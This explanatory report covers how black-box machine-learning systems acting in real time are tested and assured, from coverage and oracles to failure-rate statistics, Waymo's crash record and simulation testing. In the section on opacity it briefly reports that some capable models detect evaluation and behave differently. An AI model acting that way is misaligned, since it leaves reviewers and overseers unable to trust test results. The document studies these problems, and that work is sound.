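# Testing, explaining and reporting on black-box machine-learning systems that act in real time

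## What makes a learned system opaque, and what real-time operation adds

In machine learning, engineers don't write a system's rules themselves but collect examples, such as recorded drives or patient histories, and run an algorithm that fits a model to them. Many of the resulting systems are black boxes, which people can judge only by their inputs and outputs because the inner workings are secret or nobody can understand them. This opacity leads engineers to rely on testing and human review. Some of these systems also operate in real time, which means their output is useful only if it arrives before a deadline set by the outside world. Real-time operation makes the tests harder to design and leaves little time for human review.

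A driving model turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds. A hospital alarm monitors heart rate, breathing and oxygen level and alerts a nurse when the readings suggest a collapse. A software agent, a program built around a language model, runs commands on a company's live servers and reads the output. Someone has to decide whether each system is fit for use, and they can't tell by reading the model alone.

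### From examples to weights

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide the development of a learned system into four stages. Engineers first gather data and set part of it aside. They then choose a type of model and a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. Next, they test the model on the data they set aside. Finally, they install it alongside conventional software.

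The internal numbers are called parameters, or weights. In a neural network, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Nobody picks the value of any one weight. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

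A conventional hospital alarm program might contain the line "alert if heart rate is above 130 and oxygen saturation is below 90 percent". An engineer who reads it knows that a patient at 135 and 88 triggers an alert and a patient at 135 and 95 does not, and can change either threshold knowing which patients the change affects. An engineer can't learn this from reading a weight of 0.037 in the twelfth layer of a neural network, because the weight multiplies a quantity that already mixes heart rate, oxygen and the other inputs, and its effect on the alarm depends on the weights around it. Looking at whole neurons is not much more informative, since, as Barez and colleagues explain, single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

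In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but cannot turn at junctions. Its image-processing part has about 353 million weights and its planning part 16 million. They retrained the planning part and added a small module that feeds in the route and the car's own motion. The average score on 433 simulated scenes rose from 0.377 to 0.907 out of 1, although the retrained weights changed by only 3.9 percent. The new module contributed to the improvement, but comparing the weights before and after retraining would reveal little sign that the model had gained the ability to turn.

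The contrast with program code has limits. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can also exceed what a person can follow. And researchers do learn about networks, mostly by running them, recording their internal activity and interfering with it, which is closer to experimental biology than to reading code. Barez and colleagues describe the results as often incomplete and resource-intensive to obtain, and warn that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

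*Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), a thesis on medical AI, describes a case that shows the practical effect of this opacity. Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk when their risk was high. The team could have fixed that error in a neural network too, but they decided against using one because they could not read it, which made it hard to know what other problems needed fixing.

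### Which kinds of opacity disclosure would cure

Hatherley sets out three sources of opacity that the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. The first is secrecy, when a company withholds its code, training data or test data, usually to keep an advantage over rivals and occasionally to hide misconduct. The second is lack of expertise, like that of a motorist who opens the bonnet and doesn't know what the parts do. The third is complexity. Training adjusts a very large number of quantities together, and the result can't be broken down into steps small enough for a person to reason about.

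Disclosure is enough when a system is opaque only because it is secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical model that estimates for American courts whether a defendant will reoffend. Any trained reviewer could assess it, and only trade-secret protection prevents this. When the obstacle is lack of expertise, disclosure is still necessary, but people also need training or outside help. A hospital with no specialists gains little from receiving a file of weights, except that it can now hire someone to examine them.

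Disclosure does not remove opacity caused by complexity. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), even a system's creators, with access to the source code, the parameters and all the data sets, find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision. The line between complexity and lack of expertise is also less sharp than Burrell's scheme suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that the number of weights alone can prevent people from understanding a machine that they are fully competent to understand in principle. Adding more experts would not solve this problem. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of what a network computes from the opacity of the learning that produced it, and lists sensitivity to starting conditions among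 the causes of opacity in learning. Testers should therefore be slow to assume that a retrained model keeps its predecessor's good behaviour.

Rost adds a source of opacity that Burrell did not include. Some of the most capable models detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so even a reviewer with full access may be unable to tell what they will do in use.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that people overstate technical opacity, and that owners often use it as an excuse to withhold information. The owner of an inscrutable model can still describe its training data and main design choices, and disclose its error rates for different groups. This seems right from a tester's point of view. A hospital that learns that an alarm's training data contained few patients over eighty knows where to begin testing, even though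 it can't use that information to predict the alarm's output for the next patient.

### Testing without an answer sheet

Testing a system requires a way to decide whether each output was correct, which computer scientists call a test oracle. The old alarm's rule can serve as its oracle, because it states the right answer for every pair of readings. A learned system usually has no oracle. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper, Goodloe attributes this to the lack of a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check. Engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write a specification. For example, they may have gigabytes of bird photographs but be unable to specify what a hummingbird looks like.

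The examples then have to serve as the specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) observes that such a specification always has gaps, since nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Between the examples, engineers assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two known cases should get a response between theirs. The labels can also be wrong, because people made them.

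Each of the three illustrative systems produces outputs that are hard to judge as right or wrong. A driving plan that departs from the path a human driver took may still be good, because many paths are acceptable. A hospital finds out hours later whether a patient collapsed, and if a nurse acted on the alert, that action may have prevented the collapse that would have confirmed it. Two quite different series of commands can repair the same server, but one of them may leave damage that appears a week later.

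Testers get round this by asking narrower questions. One is whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, which they can check without knowing the correct output. In the standard definition, given by Goodloe, a classifier N is locally robust at an input x₀ if N(x) = N(x₀) for every x within a distance δ of x₀. A network that gives x₀ and all its neighbours the same wrong label passes, so the check measures consistency, not correctness. Testers can also check whether particular events occur. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether driving models can make turns in simulators, counts a turn as failed if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, does not take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. These criteria don't require a correct steering angle, but a car that runs a red light can still pass.

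### Why the requirements lead nowhere in particular

Certification of aircraft software depends on documentation. Goodloe describes how engineers refine each requirement into a specification, then a design, then code, and show at every step which requirement each piece serves. For the most critical software, the civil aviation guideline DO-178C also requires strict coverage testing. The tests must run every entry and exit point, produce every possible outcome of each decision and of each condition within it, and show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough for the old alarm: readings of 135 and 88 (alert), 135 and 95 (no alert), and 120 and 88 (no alert). This process would expose any line in the program that no requirement explained.

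Neither half of the procedure carries over to a neural network. No single weight implements "stop for pedestrians", because that behaviour depends on a great many weights, which also affect how the car drives on empty roads. Testers can try to achieve coverage by choosing inputs until every neuron has fired, but Goodloe considers that easy to do and not very meaningful. An engineer can still link a requirement to data (such as a set number of night scenes with pedestrians) and to test results, but cannot trace it to particular weights. This is one reason developers use safety cases, which are structured arguments that combine several sorts of evidence.

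Goodloe advises applying machine learning first where a checkable specification exists, as it does for aircraft collision avoidance. Where none exists, engineers can sometimes specify a limit on the whole system, such as an area that an aircraft must not leave, and use a runtime monitor to check that the system stays within that limit.

### Deadlines and the slowest case

The driving model in Gao and colleagues' *Lao Siji* makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and takes a median of 42 milliseconds to process a frame. If an obstacle comes into view just after the camera has taken a frame, it can take up to 100 milliseconds for the camera to take the next one and another 42 for the model to process it. In those 142 milliseconds, a car moving at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) travels about 4.3 metres, and its brakes have not yet begun to act.

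A median delay doesn't show the slowest frames, which matter most. If 999 frames in every thousand take 42 milliseconds and one takes 500, the median is still 42 and the mean is below 43. But at ten frames a second, the slow frame occurs about every 100 seconds, and the car travels 15 metres while it is processed. A tester needs the worst-case delay, or at least a limit that the system very rarely exceeds. Rules for conventional safety-critical software tend to forbid programming techniques that make time and memory use hard to bound. Time and memory use are fairly predictable for a network that performs the same arithmetic on every input, but not for a software agent, whose language model may write ten words or ten thousand before it issues a command. The server may have changed by then. A hospital alarm can take minutes, but it is also useless if it comes after the patient has collapsed.

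By the same arithmetic, a person cannot keep up with every output. Ten decisions a second are 36,000 an hour, and a supervisor who needed one second to judge a path would be ten decisions and 30 metres late. A nurse has time to judge an alarm that sounds, but a system that scores thirty patients once a minute produces 1,800 scores an hour. Nearly all of these scores trigger no alarm, and the patients the system misses are among those with no alarm. A person can approve an agent's commands one by one, but this slows the agent to human speed.

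### Leaving the recorded data

Every model has an operating domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to be used. The National Academies give the example of a driving system intended for motorways in daylight and good weather. Such a system should not operate outside those conditions, but if it relies on a learned component to recognise fog, that component will make mistakes too.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the training data missed part of the operating domain, because engineers trained the model in a simulator that differs from the real world, or because the mix of cases changes. Training tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so a system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients,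 where cases that were rare in training are common.

In those examples the change comes from outside, but a system in a closed loop, where its actions change its next inputs, can also cause the shift itself. On the road, the next frame a driving model receives depends on where it has just steered, whereas in a recording the next frame is always the one the human driver met. An agent's commands alter the files it reads next, and treatment after an alert alters the patient's next readings.

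Suppose a driving model errs on one recorded frame in a thousand. At ten decisions a second, it makes 200 decisions on a twenty-second recording, so the expected number of errors is 0.2, and no error affects the others. When the model drives the car, an error can affect later decisions. In the worst case, a single error puts the car somewhere that no driver in the training data ever was, and every later decision is wrong as well. The chance of at least one error in twenty seconds is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 percent, and the expected number of wrong decisions in this worst case is about 19 instead of 0.2. Over forty seconds it is about 71, nearly four times as many for a drive twice as long.

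The general result has the same shape. *DriveMLP* (2026) quotes it as an upper bound of 2T²ε on the performance gap between the expert and the imitating model, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error per step in situations that the expert reached. A car that steers back after a small error does far better than this bound, so it matters in practice how often real models do so.

The driving models that Gao and colleagues tested in *LaWanle* did not pass turns often enough in simulation. On recorded turns, four of the models produced successful plans 86 to 95 percent of the time, under a strict rule. When the six released models had to drive through turns in simulation, they passed 36 percent on average, under a more lenient rule. In one simulator, four models passed 87 to 91 percent of straight stretches but only 33 to 56 percent of turns of the same length. Inside junctions, one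 model's planned path strayed more than the allowed distance from the human's path on 2 to 3 percent of frames when the car was where the human had been, and on 12 percent when the car was where the model had driven it.

Interventions support this reading. Rotating the car 4 degrees towards the model's weaker side at the entry to a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving it 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. Correcting each plan for the car's heading error fixed about half of the failed turns tested, while corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed very few.

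These tests were run in simulators, and some of the failures reflect unfamiliar surroundings as much as accumulated error. For each of five models, the developers had trained it or reported results in one of the simulators. These models passed an average of 64 percent of turns in the simulator their developers had used and 36 percent in the other two.

Training a model on situations that result from its own driving helps. Gao and colleagues retrained the openpilot model on recorded drives, which raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19 to 51 percent. They then let it drive, had an automatic teacher work out the right path from wherever it ended up, and trained it again on the result, which raised the pass rate to 76 percent. In the two simulators where it had no training, its pass rates were 56 and 47 percent, compared with 88 percent or more for the recorded human drives.

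## Setting a pass mark and working out how much evidence it needs

Before anyone tests a driving system, someone has to decide what result counts as a pass. The usual aim, "safer than a human", leaves open which humans, on which roads, and what kind of harm. The amount of evidence required then depends mainly on how rare the harm is. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven far enough to settle some claims about its cars, but others would take many more years of driving.

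### Making the aim precise

One testable version of the aim is to show with 95 percent confidence that, on the surface streets of Phoenix outside severe weather, Waymo's cars have fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than human-driven cars on the same streets. This specifies an operating domain, an outcome, a rate, a comparison group and a confidence level.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo's cars at that time drove at any hour, in parking lots and on roads other than motorways with speed limits up to 50 miles an hour. They drove in light rain and light fog but not in thick fog, heavy rain or blowing sand. Crash data collected under these conditions are not evidence about how safely the cars would drive on snow.

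Choosing an outcome means trading off how completely it is recorded against how quickly it reveals a difference between two fleets. Minor scrapes are common enough to reveal a difference soon, but people often don't report them. An estimate cited by Kusano and colleagues is that 60 percent of damage-only crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes in the United States are not reported to the police. Deaths are almost always recorded, but they are so rare that a difference takes a very long time to show. Waymo's published comparisons mostly use outcomes in between: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and an injury that the police class as serious or fatal.

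The system's crash rate and the human benchmark should also be counted the same way. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, yet each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi company counts only its own cars and miles, so its rate is the per-car kind. Since the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, comparing that rate with human crashes per mile makes the company look almost twice as bad as it is.

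Many other systems need a unit other than miles. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, distinguish two measures. A rate of failures over time suits a system in continuous control, while a probability of failure on demand suits a system that has to act only when something else goes wrong. A hospital alarm has to act only when a patient is about to collapse, so its pass mark might be missing fewer than 5 percent of collapses on adult wards. For an agent that maintains servers, a natural mark is fewer than one destructive command per thousand tasks.

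### Joining claims in a safety case

No single claim of this kind justifies deploying a system, so developers combine several in a safety case. For a driverless taxi, the top claim might be that the service poses no unreasonable risk on the streets it covers. The supporting claims, each of which needs its own evidence, might be that the car rarely crashes inside its operating domain, that it detects when it is about to leave that domain, that it stops safely when a part fails, and that each new software version is no worse than the last.

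The claims also depend on one another. Suppose a car crashes twenty times as often in thick fog as in the conditions it was built for. If its fog detector lets it drive 0.1 percent of its miles in fog, the overall crash rate rises by about 2 percent. If the share is 5 percent, the rate nearly doubles (0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95), even if the evidence from clear weather is strong. Uncertainties also add up, so if a case depends on three measured limits, each with 95 percent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15 percent.

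UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim but lets the developer choose the crash rate. The National Academies set out the usual steps of a safety assessment. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, choose safeguards, turn them into requirements, test against those requirements, and keep watching the system in use. ISO 21448, an international standard of 2022 for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a working camera mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. In 2024 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued guidance under which developers of machine-learning applications define the operating domain and show that their data represent it.

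Some assumptions in a safety case can't be checked until the system is in real use. The National Academies give the example of a component meant to recognise unfamiliar objects. Testers can only try it on objects someone thought of, and the error rate they measure holds only if those objects resemble the ones it will encounter on the road.

Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before the release, and crash statistics as a check afterwards. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, write that a crash rate below that of human drivers does not by itself show an absence of unreasonable risk. A car that blocks a junction may hold up an ambulance without appearing in the crash statistics. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped where they were and jammed major junctions.

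### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and that every mile carries the same small, independent chance r of one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). The higher r is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of r at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and r ≈ 3/n.

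A tester can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above 3/n. This means that if the fleet's real rate were at that limit, only one such fleet in twenty would get a clean record by luck. It does not mean that the real rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit.

The same rule works for failures on demand. A hospital alarm that has caught 60 collapses and missed none has a miss rate below 3/60, or 5 percent. On wards with two collapses a week, collecting that evidence takes 30 weeks. A server agent needs to complete 3,000 tasks without a destructive command to show a rate below one in a thousand. Using 3,000 variations on a single task would not be enough, because they are not independent trials.

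Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Reported injuries are far more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive only 3.9 million miles without one to show the same for injuries.

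Even a fleet twice as safe as the average human driver would probably fail this test. It would have an expected 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and only a 22 percent chance of none. If deaths occur, the fleet has to drive further to support the same claim. The table shows how much further, using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. It takes the human rate to be 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the 2024 figure for the United States given by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*.

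| Deaths observed | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.20 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 646 million |

Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet must drive to show that it is better than human drivers, if it really is better by a given margin. With h for the human rate and a for the fleet's real rate, their formula is

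n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence and 0.842 to an 80 percent chance that the test succeeds. For a fleet that is 20 percent safer, n is about 11 billion miles. For one that is 5 percent safer it is 215 billion, because the gap between the two rates is squared.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters most for cars that are much safer than human drivers. For a fleet that is 80 percent safer, the formula gives 177 million miles. That cannot be right, because even a fleet with a perfect record would need 275 million. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million, which is about a twentieth of the 11 billion miles that people often quote from the RAND report.

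### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before driverless cars. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Such a strict limit is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

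Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, calculated how long it would take to test such software as a black box. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which fails on average once in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

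Testing is difficult partly because real-time systems handle so many inputs. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so its chance of failing on any one input has to be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time on one machine is over a million years. By the same calculation, a system that received one input a day would take 1.3 years to test.

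Finding and fixing faults does not avoid this problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so the ones that remain are rare. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

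They also explain what a failure-free record shows in terms that are easier to grasp than an upper limit. Someone who has watched a system run for t hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Even odds on a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of observation. Any greater confidence has to come from what the observer believed beforehand, and those beliefs need scientific support.

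Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their earlier message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and the test oracle limit what can be concluded from them. They also rejected the fixed numerical limit that others had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that expensive analyses are "so often wrong" when they claim that accidents are improbable enough for a system to operate.

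Driving is less demanding. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the aviation figure. A large taxi fleet can therefore gather useful evidence on public roads within a few years, although other road users bear the risk meanwhile.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. It says its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a rate 95 percent lower. These figures imply about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of 3 or fewer such crashes would be around 2 in 10²¹, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The table above gives an upper limit of 7.75 for 3 crashes, which is 13 percent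 of the human number.

Waymo also counts fewer of the more frequent outcomes, with 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The reduction varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up about half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still have.

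City figures need more caution. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet no better than them would have had no serious crashes about 15 percent of the time. Waymo also reports a 100 percent reduction in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes, so having none there is strong evidence of a real reduction.

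The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by car insurers, published an outside check in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the institute's researchers started with the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to the federal road safety agency from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place, which left 736 crashes.

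Companies report much less serious crashes than human drivers do, so the researchers judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported each crash to the police. They counted crashes in which an airbag went off and excluded those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. By this standard, 22 percent of the crashes remained. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and the car was driverless in 64 of those. Federal rules don't require companies to disclose mileage and only Waymo does so voluntarily, so the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for its rivals.

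Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure.

The researchers used a good deal of judgement in filtering the crashes, but the filtering would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. A 68 percent reduction means human drivers would have had about 200 crashes where Waymo had 64. If the researchers had wrongly discarded as many driverless Waymo crashes as they kept, the total would be 128, still 36 percent below the human figure. Much smaller errors could overturn the San Francisco result. The analysis is independent, but the mileage data comes from Waymo.

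### Deaths

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives the latest count of fatal crashes, from January 2026. It reports two involving Waymo vehicles in about 127 million miles, and says Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated that Waymo's rate was worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles.

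Two events are too few to support that comparison. The 95 percent range for Waymo's rate is 0.19 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, or from a sixth of the national rate to nearly five times it. A fleet as safe as the average American driver would have two or more deaths over the distance Waymo drove about 45 percent of the time.

The units don't match either. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, point out that the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, and divides by the miles driven by all vehicles. A taxi company's figure includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. The comparable human figure is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile, which is higher than the number of fatal crashes per mile. The national figure also covers motorways and country roads, where Waymo had driven little or not at all.

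Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it says it has too few miles for a meaningful result. Zipper criticises this because data on serious injuries are more likely to be missing. If the combined category contained about 3 crashes by June 2026, no more than about 3 had been fatal, excluding any for which Waymo had not obtained a police report and any in which its car was parked or untouched. Three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would give an upper limit of 2.9 per 100 million, more than twice the national death rate. The record therefore does not establish whether Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, though the large fall in serious crashes makes it likely.

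Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that a clear comparison would need about 2 billion miles. At the national rate, 24 people would die over that distance, so 15 or fewer deaths would show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet was safer. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about eight more years to reach 2 billion miles.

### One record, many software versions

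All these totals pool every software version that has driven Waymo's cars without a human driver, but a tester has to judge the version that will drive them next. If a version stays in use for six weeks and the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, that version covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the upper limit on its death rate is 3 in 24 million, or 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is more than ten times the national rate. Waymo would have to run the same version for more than a year without a death to get the limit down to the national rate.

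Serious crashes provide more evidence about a single version. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or about five in 24 million. If the version had none in that distance, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.125 per million, 40 percent below the benchmark. With one crash the limit would be 0.198, just below the benchmark, and with two the tester could no longer claim any improvement on it.

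Injury crashes of all kinds happen often enough to reveal a version that has become much worse. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 per million miles, a version would have about 16 in six weeks. If a new version doubled that rate, a test with a false-alarm rate below 5 percent would detect the change more than nine times in ten after six weeks, but less than a third of the time after one week. Some faults, such as driving past stopped school buses, hardly affect these counts. Waymo issued a recall over that fault in December 2025.

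Pooling the miles does not set a limit for each version. A version that was no safer than human drivers would average five serious crashes in its six weeks, but about a quarter of the time it would have three or fewer. So even if every other version had no serious crashes, a total of three would not rule out one such version at the usual 95 percent confidence.

Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, also doubted that it was fair to compare the combined record of versions 1.0 to 3.0 with that of human drivers. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version weakens the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. The company relies on its safety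 case to judge each new version.

A city that wants to know how the service has affected its streets so far should use the pooled record. That record is only indirect evidence about the next release, because it bears on how well the company develops and checks its software. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for such evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty good releases this is 21/22, so the next one has about a 4.5 percent chance of falling short. The formula assumes that the releases are alike, so it suits a routine update better than a rewritten planner.

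### Disputes over the human benchmark

Liu also considers it unfair to compare Waymo's cars with human driving in general, because the cars have mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. This is a good argument against using national averages, but a weaker one against Waymo's own benchmark, which leaves out motorways, uses crash records from the counties where the cars operate, and gives more weight to the areas where they drive most. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

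Weighting the human crash rate by area favours Waymo when its cars drive in dangerous districts. Scanlon and colleagues cite a finding that, after the commercial launch in San Francisco, the human crash rate for the areas the cars served was over 30 percent higher than the county's. If that margin still applied, removing the weighting would lower Waymo's reported 90 percent reduction in San Francisco injury crashes to about 87 percent. The correction for crashes that people do not report has a larger effect. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not make this correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments, so those figures, if anything, understate its advantage.

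The average human driver is also an undemanding standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its cars with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulation, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It cites an insurance study over 25 million miles that used a stricter benchmark of newer cars, which tend to have better safety equipment. Injury claims were 90 percent lower than for those cars, and 92 percent lower than for all human-driven cars. The stricter benchmark addresses the difference in equipment, but it doesn't show whether a Waymo is safer than a sober, careful driver.

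Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers. For that reason alone, he would expect a third as much harm to occupants as in ordinary taxis. Waymo answers that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent, which suggests that empty seats explain little of the result.

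Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim means little without information on how much remote staff help the cars. Waymo points to an outside audit, which found that its remote assistance follows industry practice, but the audit does not give the number of crashes that remote staff prevented. The crash record is therefore evidence about the cars and their remote staff together, so a company that cut those staff could not assume that the record would continue.

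Analysts can also go wrong by choosing the benchmark after seeing the data. With many outcomes, cities and crash types to pick from, some comparison will look favourable by chance. Scanlon and colleagues recommend that companies publish their benchmarks before the miles accumulate, and estimate when each comparison will become meaningful. Published benchmarks still need updating because human driving changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

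A crash rate per mile also doesn't account for how much people drive. Zipper calculates that if driverless cars were 20 percent safer and increased total driving by 30 percent, crashes would rise by 4 percent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Such a rise is unlikely with reductions as large as Waymo's. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, people would have to travel more than five times as far to cancel the gain. With the 68 percent reduction that IIHS found in police-reportable crashes, they would have to travel about three times as far.

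## Searching for failures in simulation

Waymo could measure its crash rate only after its cars had driven millions of miles. Before a release, testers look for failures in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody and testers can replay them repeatedly. But a good driving system rarely crashes in ordinary simulated traffic either, so if testers simply let it drive, nearly all their runs will end without a crash.

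Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), simulated a car driving 400 metres along a two-lane motorway among vehicles that copied recorded human behaviour. The car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs. To estimate that rate to within 30 percent, with 90 percent confidence, a tester needs about 30 crashes ((1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30), which would take about 190 million runs.

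The best method depends on what testers want to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A developer looking for faults to fix can work from a list of failures. But if a system must keep its failure rate below a set limit to pass, testers need an estimate of the probability of failure, which even a long list of failures doesn't provide.

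### Scenario libraries

Testers can skip uneventful driving by starting each run just before something difficult happens, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites CommonRoad, a set of benchmark scenes for motion planning, as one source of such tests. Testers then vary the details. With 20 values each for the gap, the speed difference and the braking force, a single cut-in scene produces 8,000 runs.

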